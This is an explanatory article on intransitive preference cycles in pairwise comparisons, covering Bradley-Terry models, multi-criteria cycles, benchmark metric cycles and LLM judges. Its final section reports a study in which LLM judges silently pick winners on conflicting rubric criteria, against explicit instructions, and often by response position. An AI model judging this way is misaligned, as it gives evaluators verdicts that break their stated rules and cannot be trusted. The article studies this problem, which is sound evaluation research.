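# Intransitive preference cycles in pairwise judgments: noise or several criteria?

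## What is a preference cycle, and why can no single score produce one?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better, such as which of two wines tastes nicer or which of two drafts is stronger. People find this easier than ranking a long list, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, and it can separate items that would get the same score on a rating form. A football match that one team wins gives the same kind of data, although nobody judges the teams. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list applications to wine tasting, college sports, chess, animal behaviour, the choice of fonts, educational assessment and, more recently, the development of large language models.

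Public leaderboards rank language models by collecting votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train language models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes how human labellers choose between responses, developers fit a reward model that gives each response a single number, and the developers then tune the language model towards responses with high numbers. Leaderboards and reward models both turn pairwise comparisons into one number per item.

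The judge is the person, panel or LLM judge that makes the comparison. An LLM judge is a large language model asked to compare or score outputs. A criterion is one respect in which the judge evaluates the items, such as accuracy or brevity, and a rubric is the written list of criteria that the judge receives. If one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, a rubric that lists only "accuracy" and "brevity" does not settle which should win. A trade-off rule is a rule that settles such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of choosing a design for a new building, where cost, sustainability, aesthetics and fire safety all count. People making such choices often weigh the aspects by feel, which is practical but does not ensure that their decisions are consistent with one another.

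Suppose that a judge prefers draft A to draft B, B to C, and C to A. This is a preference cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. Statisticians call a cycle of three items a circular triad. A cycle breaks transitivity, the rule that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The cause of such cycles is not entirely clear. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say they arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. They don't test this explanation, and chance or a slanted question can also produce cycles. However, we can prove what a cycle rules out.

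### The proof and its converse

A scalar utility assigns each item a single number, written u(A), u(B) and so on, and the judge prefers the item with the higher number. Suppose such a utility existed for the three drafts.

1. The judge prefers A to B, so u(A) > u(B).
2. The judge prefers B to C, so u(B) > u(C), and therefore u(A) > u(C).
3. The judge prefers C to A, so u(C) > u(A), which contradicts line 2.

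The same argument rules out cycles of any length. It holds wherever the scores come from and whatever they measure, so no method of giving each item a single score can produce a cycle.

The converse also holds, at least for a finite set of items. If the judge's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two items the judge either prefers one or holds them equal, and transitive, including across ties, then a scalar utility exists. One such utility scores each item by the number of items, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the judge prefers A to B, then by transitivity A's count includes every item in B's count. It also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so A scores higher. If A and B tie, their scores are equal. Course notes from Simon Fraser University give the theorem in both directions.

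Scores built this way represent only the order of preference. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the same preferences as 900, 2, −40, so the size of the gap between two scores has no meaning without a further assumption.

For reward models, Liu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem about populations. They count one response as preferred to another when more than half of the people prefer it, and they assume that no pair splits exactly evenly. A reward model "captures" these preferences if it always gives the higher reward to the response that the majority prefers. This requirement is deliberately weak, since the reward need not predict the size of the majority. They show that such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. When there is a cycle, no assignment of rewards can capture the preferences, whatever formula developers use.

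The Condorcet paradox is an old example of a cycle. Suppose one third of the people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, one third rank them B, C, A, and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual's preferences do. Anyone who finds a cycle in a table of votes should therefore check early whether one judge or many cast the votes.

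Liu and colleagues also show that, without ties, any cycle implies a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, and compare A with C. If C wins, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A wins, then A, C and D form one. In a longer cycle, the same step either finds a triad or shortens the cycle by one item, so an evaluator can detect any cycle by checking every set of three items. With ties, this check can miss a cycle. If A ties with C and B ties with D, the four-item cycle remains, but no three of the items form a circular triad.

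Conversely, if a table has no cycles, some score fits it, but we can't tell from this how the judge arrived at the preferences. A judge who adds up ten criteria with fixed weights ends up with one number per item, just as a judge who looks at only one criterion does.

### Choices that vary

So far the judge has given a single, final answer for each pair, but real judges waver. The choice probability p(A,B) is how often a judge picks A over B when the same comparison is repeated many times. If ties are not allowed, p(B,A) is 1 minus p(A,B). Liu and colleagues use the same kind of quantity for the share of people who prefer A. The algebra below applies to both readings, although a probability of 60% can describe either one judge who wavers or a hundred judges who are each decided but disagree with one another.

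When choices are described by probabilities, a cycle means that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time. This is a stronger finding than one circular triad in a single pass through the pairs, which a wavering judge can produce by chance.

Transitivity now needs restating, and it comes in more than one strength.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
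- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** under the same condition, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

The weak form applies the ordinary rule to which item wins more often, so a cycle breaks it. The strong form also constrains the size of the win. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that the strong form holds exactly when the items can be ordered so that moving to a higher item never lowers the win rate against any fixed opponent.

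The Bradley–Terry model goes further and fixes the rates exactly. Each item has a positive worth, and

p(A,B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B).

An item with worth 3 beats an item with worth 1 in three comparisons out of four. The odds of A over B, which are p(A,B) divided by p(B,A), are just the ratio of the two worths. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. If s(A) is the logarithm of A's worth, then

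log-odds of A over B = s(A) − s(B).

Log-odds are zero when the judge picks both items equally often, positive when A wins more often, and negative when B does. A rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.41, and a rate of 90% to about 2.20. Hamilton and colleagues trace the model to Zermelo, who published it for chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. The reward models described above are normally based on this model, and the Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it.

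Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and the strong form requires at least 80%. Bradley–Terry allows only a single value, about 90.3%, because the odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 multiply to 28 to 3. Any table that fits Bradley–Terry also satisfies the strong form, because two log-odds that are zero or more add up to at least the larger of them.

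Strong stochastic transitivity may be too strict for ordinary choices. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that the classic characterisations of binary choice, from Debreu and Luce onwards, impose it and ignore how differentiated the two options are. The paper's own model lets the degree of differentiation vary from pair to pair. Suppose one beach holiday is slightly nicer than another, and nicer than a week in the mountains by the same amount. The choice between the two beaches is easier, so a judge's answers to it will be steadier. Such a judge can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity in some comparisons and violate it in others, even though every majority choice follows a single ordering. A violation is therefore not a cycle, and an evaluator should not report it as one.

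### The loop rule

Under Bradley–Terry, start at A, go round through B and C, and add up the log-odds on the way back to A:

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop sum to zero (the loop rule), because every score enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The rule also works in reverse. If the log-odds around every three-item loop sum to zero, we can choose any item as a reference, score it 0, and score each other item by its log-odds against the reference. Because the loop through the reference and any two other items sums to zero, the log-odds between those two items equal the difference of their scores. So the loop rule and the Bradley–Terry model are the same condition, as long as no rate is exactly 0% or 100%. This route to the model goes back to a 1955 paper by Good, and Hamilton and colleagues present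 it under the name "transitivity of odds".

Hamilton and colleagues retell Jech's argument for why odds should multiply along a chain. Suppose A and C never meet, and the only evidence is one comparison of A with B and one of B with C. If A beats B and B beats C, this is counted as a win for A over C. If both results go the other way, it is counted as a win for C. If the results are mixed, no winner is declared and both comparisons are repeated. The odds of A over C are then the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Jech held this to be the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". Their reservation seems fair, because the argument shows what indirect evidence would suggest about A and C, and a judge who sees them side by side may disagree.

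The rule has a second form without logarithms. Multiply the three choice probabilities in one direction round the loop, then in the other direction, and Bradley–Terry makes the two products equal:

p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(A,C) × p(C,B) × p(B,A).

The left side is the probability that a single pass through the three pairs gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. A judge who follows Bradley–Terry will therefore sometimes produce cycles, but both directions are equally likely.

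If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, then each log-odds is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and the three sum to about 1.22. Since the sum is not zero, no Bradley–Terry scores fit these probabilities. In the second form, the products are 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, so one direction of the cycle occurs more than three times as often as the other.

Switching from Bradley–Terry to its main rival, the Thurstone model, does not let a single score produce the 60% cycle. The Thurstone model also sets the win rate by the difference between two scores, but it uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Cattelan treats both as members of one family, in which p(A,B) is a function F of A's score minus B's. In every model of this family with a strictly increasing F, A beats B more than half the time exactly when A's score is higher, so the three-line proof still applies.

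The loop sum can also be nonzero when there is no cycle. The table below uses the earlier example, in which A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, and varies the rate for A against C.

| How often A beats C | Sum of log-odds round the loop | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.64 | None; the three items form a cycle |
| 60% | 1.83 | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| 85% | 0.50 | Weak and strong stochastic transitivity |
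| 90.3% | 0 | Both, and Bradley–Terry |

The 60% row has no cycle, but its loop sum of 1.83 is larger than the 1.22 of the real cycle above. The size of the loop sum only measures distance from Bradley–Terry. To detect a cycle, one has to check which side of 50% each rate falls on. Even the distance from Bradley–Terry can be an artefact of the scale. If the judge followed the Thurstone model with the same two starting rates, A would beat C about 91.4% of the time, and the loop sum would be about −0.13 even though a single score per item would fully explain the preferences.

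Measured rates sometimes follow the loop rule closely. Cattelan reports the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared pairs of universities for a semester abroad. Leaving out those with no preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91, and Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59. Multiplying these odds gives a prediction that London should beat Milan about 80.7% of the time. The students chose London over Milan by 221 to 56, or 79.8%. The loop sum is about 0.06, a gap that could easily occur by chance with a few hundred answers.

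The loop sum uses log-odds rather than percentages because the same shift in percentage points can change the odds by very different amounts. A shift from 50% to 59.9% takes the odds from 1 to about 1.5, while one from 90% to 99.9% takes them from 9 to 999. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) also uses log-odds, defining the intransitivity of a pair as the shift in log-odds between its true win rate and the rate under Bradley–Terry. If a judge picks A over B every time, the log-odds are infinite and the loop sum is meaningless, but the proof with u(A), u(B) and u(C) still works.

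### Ties

Judges who are allowed to call ties can violate transitivity in a milder way. Suppose a judge calls A and B tied, and B and C tied, but prefers A to C. No plain scalar utility fits these judgments, because the ties require u(A) = u(B) = u(C) while the preference requires u(A) > u(C). The judgments still don't form a cycle, because the only strict preference is for A over C.

The standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a series of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so each cup ties with its neighbour, but someone who dislikes sweet coffee still prefers the first cup to the last. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, concluded that people do not discriminate utility perfectly, and that theories which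 assume transitive ties require finer discrimination than people have.

A model with one score per item can produce intransitive ties if the judge prefers A to B only when u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than some threshold. With u(A) = 2, u(B) = 1, u(C) = 0 and a threshold of 1.5, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Strict preferences stay transitive, because two gaps that each exceed the threshold add up to a gap that exceeds it too. Statistical models of comparison data also use thresholds. In the Vienna survey, Cattelan fits a threshold of 0.153 for "no preference" answers, on a scale where London scores about 0.43 higher than Paris.

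One can loosen the repair further by letting the threshold differ from pair to pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such scores and thresholds exist for a finite set of items if and only if the strict preferences contain no cycle. A single score with these thresholds can therefore account for any pattern of ties, but not for a cycle. It is safer to record ties as ties, because forcing the judge to pick a winner turns each tie into a strict preference. If a coin flip or some minor criterion decides those picks, the result can be a cycle that the judge's own answers did not contain.

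### What a cycle can cost

The money pump is a well-known argument in philosophy and economics that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with the first published example, from 1955. A new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean offers A, then lets the professor swap A for C, C for B and B for A, at $20 a swap. The professor gladly pays each time and ends up with A again, $60 poorer. The argument assumes that money can be combined freely with the items and that every preferred swap is worth some payment. A professor who foresees the whole scheme can also refuse to start, although Gustafsson builds other versions that work against people with foresight. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, denies that rationality always requires transitivity. Either way, the argument is about what a cycle may cost someone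 who acts on it. It applies equally whether the professor's preferences came from weighing prestige against salary or from momentary confusion, so it can't help identify the source of a cycle.

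## How do several criteria turn into a cycle?

Suppose a rubric lists accuracy, completeness and brevity, and a judge has scored three answers from 1 to 3 on each.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The rubric has no trade-off rule, so the judge has to supply one. An obvious choice is to pick the answer that wins on most criteria. A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on completeness and brevity. These verdicts form a cycle, although the judge has made no mistake and would give the same verdicts again.

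The judge might instead choose whichever answer has the largest lead on any single criterion. A leads B by one point on accuracy and one on completeness, but B leads by two on brevity, so B wins. C beats B with a two-point lead on completeness, and A beats C with a two-point lead on accuracy. The same nine scores therefore produce the opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. Cattelan, like Raheja and Pochhi, attributes some systematic cycles to different aspects prevailing in different comparisons.

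### Fixed weights

If the judge weights accuracy at 0.5, completeness at 0.3 and brevity at 0.2 and adds the weighted scores, A totals 2.3, B 1.9 and C 1.8, so the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Other weights might change the order, but none would produce a cycle, because each answer would still have a single total. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, states this for any set of criteria that share a common scale, and adds that combining them non-linearly makes no difference. The judge could multiply the three scores, or refuse to give a high total to any inaccurate answer, and still avoid a cycle, as long as the judge works out each answer's total without looking at the other answer.

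Several criteria therefore produce a cycle only if the trade-off between them changes from pair to pair. This can happen even when the judge follows one rule throughout. For example, always choosing the option that wins on the most criteria is a stable rule, but it doesn't fix how many points of brevity one point of accuracy is worth.

To rule out a cycle, the weights also have to multiply the scores, not the wins. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weighted scores of A, B and C are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, so there is no cycle. If the judge instead adds up the weights of the criteria on which each answer wins, the same weights produce a cycle, because A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by 0.7 to 0.3, and C beats A by 0.6 to 0.4.

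Judges may count wins because the criteria have no common scale. They can easily tell which answer is shorter, but it is hard to say how many words of brevity would make up for one factual error. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about combining several rankings into one, applies to a judge who knows only the order of the answers on each criterion. Klimenko applies the theorem to pairwise preferences. If a rule always picks a winner, doesn't simply copy one criterion, respects unanimous agreement among the criteria, and compares two items without regard to any third, then with more than two items, some combination of rankings will make the rule cycle.

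Written instructions can also produce a cycle if different clauses apply to different pairs. Klimenko's example is an imaginary safety regulation for the manager of a site where a fire has broken out. The manager must stay on site while there is no immediate danger, so monitoring the fire beats evacuating. The manager must also lead staff in containing an emergency, so fighting the fire beats monitoring it. But the manager must evacuate when staff are in significant danger, so evacuating beats fighting the fire. Each clause is sensible, but anyone who obeys all three has cyclic preferences.

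### Ignoring small gaps

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a rule that sounds even more reasonable. Suppose three new answers have these scores out of ten for accuracy and brevity, in that order: A (8,1), B (7,2) and C (6,3). The judge cares much more about accuracy but knows that the scores are rough. If two answers are within 1.5 points on accuracy, the judge treats them as equally accurate and picks the shorter one.

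1. A and B differ by one point on accuracy, so brevity decides and B wins.
2. B and C also differ by one point, so brevity decides again and C wins.
3. A and C differ by two points, so accuracy decides and A wins.

The result is a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and later tested whether people use it. In his example, an employer hires the more intelligent applicant unless the two are within three IQ points, and then hires the more experienced one. The rule also works with more criteria. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) describe a judge who goes through the criteria in order and stops at the first one on which the two items differ by more than a fixed threshold.

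If the judge used only accuracy, it would have intransitive ties, as in Luce's semiorders, but no cycle. Adding brevity turns both ties into strict preferences for the less accurate option, which completes the cycle.

Fixed weights can fail to prevent a cycle when the judge ignores gaps below a threshold. If the judge compares the first three answers using the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but ignores any gap below 1.5 points on any criterion, only one gap in each pair is large enough to count. The weights then no longer matter, and the judge reproduces the largest-gap cycle. Klimenko credits the general result to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Ignoring small gaps on a single criterion produces only intransitive ties, but with three or more independent criteria it can produce a full cycle. Two criteria can also produce one, unless their thresholds are equal once weighted.

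Rounding each answer's score separately doesn't create a cycle. Suppose the judge puts accuracy scores of 7 and above in a high band and all others in a low band, and uses brevity to choose within a band. B then beats A on brevity, and both beat C on accuracy, so the order is B, A, C. The drawback is that the boundary is arbitrary. A and B are one point apart, and so are B and C, but the judge ignores the first gap and acts on the second.

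### Comparing criterion by criterion

Tversky placed these rules in a wider family, the additive-difference model. The judge takes the two items' values on one criterion, subtracts one from the other, and converts the gap into an advantage or disadvantage. After doing this for every criterion, the judge adds up the results:

φ₁(gap on criterion 1) + φ₂(gap on criterion 2) + φ₃(gap on criterion 3).

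The item with the positive total wins. Each φ, called a difference function, determines how much a gap of a given size counts on that criterion. φ must increase continuously with the gap, and reversing the gap must reverse the sign of φ.

In each comparison in the three-answer example, one answer leads by one point on two criteria, and the other leads by two points on the third. If the judge uses the same difference function for all three criteria, the shape of that function determines the outcome.

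| How much a gap of size d counts | Two one-point gaps | One two-point gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d | 2 | 1.41 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| d | 2 | 2 | All three tie |
| d² | 2 | 4 | B over A, C over B, A over C |

In the extreme form of the top row, every gap counts equally whatever its size, which amounts to counting wins. In the extreme form of the bottom row, the largest gap decides. The lexicographic semiorder is another limiting case, in which the difference function for accuracy stays at zero until the accuracy gap reaches the threshold.

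Tversky proved when such a judge is transitive for every possible set of items.

- With one criterion, the judge is always transitive.
- With two criteria, the judge is transitive if and only if the two difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit.
- With three or more criteria, the judge is transitive if and only if every difference function is a straight line, so that doubling a gap doubles its effect.

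Straight-line difference functions amount to fixed weights. So for three or more criteria, the only transitive judges in this family are the ones who could have scored each item separately. This result concerns all possible items, so a judge with curved difference functions must cycle on some of them, though perhaps not on the answers in a particular test.

Cycles are harder to produce with two criteria. If both use the same φ, then φ(x) + φ(y) is positive exactly when φ(x) is greater than φ(−y), which happens exactly when x + y is positive. The judge therefore reaches the same preference as if they had simply added the gaps. With a third criterion this argument no longer works, since two small advantages need not count the same as one advantage twice as large.

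If the two difference functions have different shapes, a cycle can appear without the judge ignoring anything. For example, a judge might compare the earlier answers A (8,1), B (7,2) and C (6,3) by counting an accuracy gap as 0.7 times its square and a brevity gap at face value. Between A and B, or B and C, accuracy contributes 0.7 and brevity 1, so the shorter answer wins. Between A and C, accuracy contributes 2.8 and brevity 2, so A wins, which completes the same cycle as before. Tversky stressed that a judge can use all the information and still produce a cycle, because most earlier explanations had assumed that people switch attention between criteria and discard information.

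According to Tversky, people compare items one criterion at a time, instead of totalling each item, because it is easier. Two candidates' intelligence scores are in the same units, so they are easier to compare than intelligence and emotional stability are to combine. Comparing by criterion shows immediately when one item is slightly better on everything. A house buyer can also let a difference in style cancel a difference in location, and then decide only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

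Tversky also argued that people are more likely to form a total for each item when they see the items one at a time, and to compare items criterion by criterion when they see the criteria one at a time. He contrasted a campaign in which each candidate presents a whole programme with one in which the candidates answer each other issue by issue. If he was right, the same judge's preferences could be transitive or cyclic depending on how the information is presented.

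### Pass or fail

A judge who marks each criterion as pass or fail and prefers the answer with more passes can never produce a cycle, because an answer's number of passes doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with.

Counting wins gives the same result here. Neither answer wins a criterion that both pass or both fail, so A wins only the criteria that A passes and B fails, and B wins only those that B passes and A fails. A's wins minus B's wins therefore equals A's passes minus B's passes. The same holds for any additive-difference rule. A gap can only be 1, 0 or −1, so each difference function is determined by its value at 1, which acts as a fixed weight.

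If a score of 2 or more counts as a pass, A passes on accuracy and completeness, B on accuracy and brevity, and C on completeness and brevity. Each has two passes, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. However, this scoring no longer distinguishes a 3 from a 2.

This guarantee has two limits. If the judge breaks ties with an overall impression of each pair, those impressions can form a cycle. The guarantee also requires that an answer's marks stay the same whatever it is compared with. If a judge passes A for brevity beside a long answer but fails it beside a short one, A's count depends on the comparison.

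### Pooling several orderings

From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on completeness; and B, C, A on brevity. These are the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, with criteria in place of voters. The arithmetic is the same whether the rankings belong to people, to criteria or to one person's changing moods.

Now suppose the judge picks one criterion at random for each comparison instead of counting wins. If all the criteria are equally likely, the choice probabilities match the two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's vote. This is a mixture of orderings, in which each judgment follows a ranking drawn at random from a set. The choice probabilities form a cycle even though every ranking in the set is free of cycles.

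Even a single criterion can produce a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. He offers each pair 30 times, and she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. She always chooses the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her choices form no cycle on any single day, but they do when the student pools the three days.

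Mixtures of orderings cannot produce arbitrarily strong cycles, however. For any mixture,

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

In any ordering of three items, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true. The sum of their three probabilities is the average number of true statements across the mixture of orderings, so it cannot exceed 2. Regenwetter and colleagues write the same condition as p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1 and call it a triangle inequality. With forced choices among up to five items, some mixture of orderings fits the probabilities if and only if every such inequality holds. With six or more items, the inequalities are necessary but not sufficient.

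Condorcet's equal thirds reach the limit of 2 exactly. If each item in the cycle beats the next 60% of the time, the sum is 1.8 and a mixture can explain the cycle, but at 70% the sum is 2.1, which is too high for any mixture.

Tables without a cycle can also exceed the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues give the student a friend whose adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. A wins most often and C least often, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. But p(C,A) is 30%, so the sum is 2.1. An adviser who always had some consistent ranking in mind would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This adviser therefore cannot be consistent at every moment, although the adviser with the cycle may be.

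Suppose that at each moment the judge has a definite preference on all three pairs. Then the amount by which the sum exceeds 2 is the smallest possible share of the time that the judge's preferences are cyclic. This is because cyclic preferences can make all three statements true, while any other set of preferences makes at most two true. If the sum is 2.4, for example, the judge must have cyclic preferences at least 40% of the time.

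These arguments assume that the ordering the judge uses does not depend on the pair being compared. The largest-gap rule breaks this assumption. A judge following this rule also uses one criterion at a time, and each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but the criterion depends on the pair. The three probabilities in the direction of the cycle are then all 1, so they add up to 3. A sum above 2 therefore rules out a random mixture of rankings, but it doesn't show whether the judge weighed several criteria together or judged each pair on one criterion, which depended on the pair. A sum below 2 doesn't establish a mixture, because other processes can give the same probabilities.

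### Cycles among benchmark metrics

Real measurements can line up in the way that Condorcet's paradox requires. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The results came from HELM, an evaluation framework that records several metrics for each model. They treated each metric as a voter and counted one model as better than another if more metrics favoured it. On the subject of formal logic, three of the models had these results:

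| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, lower time and lower length are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This cycle follows from fixed measurements and a voting rule, so inconsistent judging didn't cause it. But the rule gives a lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy the same weight as a difference of 0.17 bytes in length, which hardly any user would do.

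Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They used six metrics: accuracy, running time, output length in bytes, output length in tokens, log-probability and perplexity. In each subject they tried every set of three metrics with every set of three models that had complete data, and they counted the subject if they found a single cycle. Six metrics give 20 sets of three and 23 models give 1,771, so they could check up to 35,420 combinations per subject. When two models were nearly tied on a metric, they ignored that metric for that pair. This keeps out meaningless wins, but it also means that a single metric can decide which model wins, much as in a lexicographic semiorder. The result therefore shows that cycles exist in most subjects, but not that they are common within a subject.

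A separate count gives a better idea of how common cycles are. Across many sets of three models and three metrics, 98.3% of the majority results were transitive, compared with 94.4% for random rankings. Three strict rankings of three models produce a majority cycle only in the Condorcet pattern, where each model comes first once, second once and last once. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. The real metrics produced fewer cycles than chance would, but four of the six were variants of accuracy, which tend to agree with one another. When the metrics were one measure each of accuracy, time and length, majority voting ranked sets of three to nine models transitively in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or about 81%.

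Criteria can disagree sharply without producing a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 with two versions of GPT-4 on the subject of human aging, and each model is best on one metric. Majority voting still gives a clear order, because one version of GPT-4 is not worst on any metric. With three items and three strict rankings, an item that never comes last prevents a majority cycle. The three-answer example has no such item, because A is worst on brevity, B on completeness and C on accuracy.

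## Can a judge change criteria between comparisons without anyone noticing?

A change of criterion is easy to miss when the rubric has no rule for weighing criteria against each other and the evaluator records only which item won. The judge then settles each conflict between criteria without leaving a record of how. Suppose a rubric lists accuracy, completeness and brevity, and a judge compares three explanations of how to descale a kettle.

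| Answer | Factual errors | Steps covered, out of five | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 300 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 180 |

1. A is slightly more accurate and complete than B but five times as long, so the judge picks B for brevity.
2. C covers all five steps and B covers only two, so the judge picks C for completeness.
3. C has two errors and A has none, so the judge picks A for accuracy.

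In the log, B beat A, C beat B, and A beat C. Anyone who checks a single verdict against the rubric will find a criterion that supports it. The cycle is the only sign that the deciding criterion changed, and a judge who guessed could have produced the same cycle. If the evaluator never compares C with A, there is no cycle in the log, and the results fit the ranking C, B, A, although the judge would have picked A over C.

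Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use "silent value completion" to describe a judge declaring a winner without stating the extra premise the verdict needs. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other briefly recommends a single option. Each passes two of the rubric's four criteria. If the first answer's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the second's have 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and the rubric allows both weightings.

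### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to find out what judges do when criteria conflict. A program generated 700 simple tasks, such as saying which of 66 and 11 is larger, with four responses to each. Pairing the responses gave 4,200 comparisons. Each response passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289 pairs, the results are identical. In the remaining 1,345 pairs, the criteria conflict because each response is better on at least one criterion.

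In the main test, the judges saw only a list of five entries, each saying whether a criterion favoured A, B or neither, and did not read the responses themselves. Their instructions were to answer "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, and explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, took this test without step-by-step reasoning. All six correctly answered every pair that had no conflict, so they could read the lists and apply the easy parts of the rule. They still picked winners on 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Pan and colleagues then repeated the test with the two responses swapped to check for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an item because of where it is shown.

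| Judge | Conflicts on which it picked a winner, out of 1,345 | Conflicts on which it picked the same response in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 0 |

Most of the picks changed when the two responses switched order. GLM-4-9B chose whichever response came first on 766 of the conflicts. A total of 577 choices stayed the same in both orders, and all of them favored the response that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned that majority rule. On the 518 conflicts where the criteria split evenly, no judge picked the same response in both orders.

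Pan and colleagues did not measure cycles, though they could have, since comparing all four responses to each task gives 2,800 sets of three. But a majority count on pass/fail criteria cannot cycle, as the previous section showed, so the 577 stable choices could not have formed a cycle among themselves. A judge can therefore apply a hidden trade-off to every conflict and still produce no cycles. An evaluator who finds no cycles can't conclude that the judge kept to the rubric.

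The lists also left out the names of the criteria, so a judge couldn't tell which entry stood for correctness and had little except the count to base its choice on. The main test therefore shows that judges will supply a missing rule, but not whether they would favour correctness in one pair and concision in the next.

In another part of the study, the same six judges read the actual responses and said which was better overall. They could declare a tie and were not told to withhold judgment. On 895 conflicts from a separate set of tasks, they picked a winner at least 97% of the time. Pan and colleagues then looked for a single set of fixed weights that would explain all of a judge's picks. Any such set left at least 12.6% to 32.0% of the picks unexplained, depending on the judge.

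Position bias looks like a better explanation for this misfit than a trade-off that changes from pair to pair, though either would produce it. Swapping the responses changed between 22.2% and 64.6% of a judge's verdicts, beyond the changes that appeared when the judge saw the same prompt again. Apart from one tie, the six judges rank in the same order on how much the swap affected them and how badly fixed weights fit their picks. In the test with lists, position accounts for the whole misfit. A single set of weights fits all the verdicts that remain after one is dropped from each pair where the judge chose the same position twice.

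### Judges that reason

When the rule is explicit, step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminates picks that the rule doesn't support. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible list of five results, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the models picked a winner in about 21% of 9,720 judgments where the results conflicted, compared with only two such picks with reasoning on.

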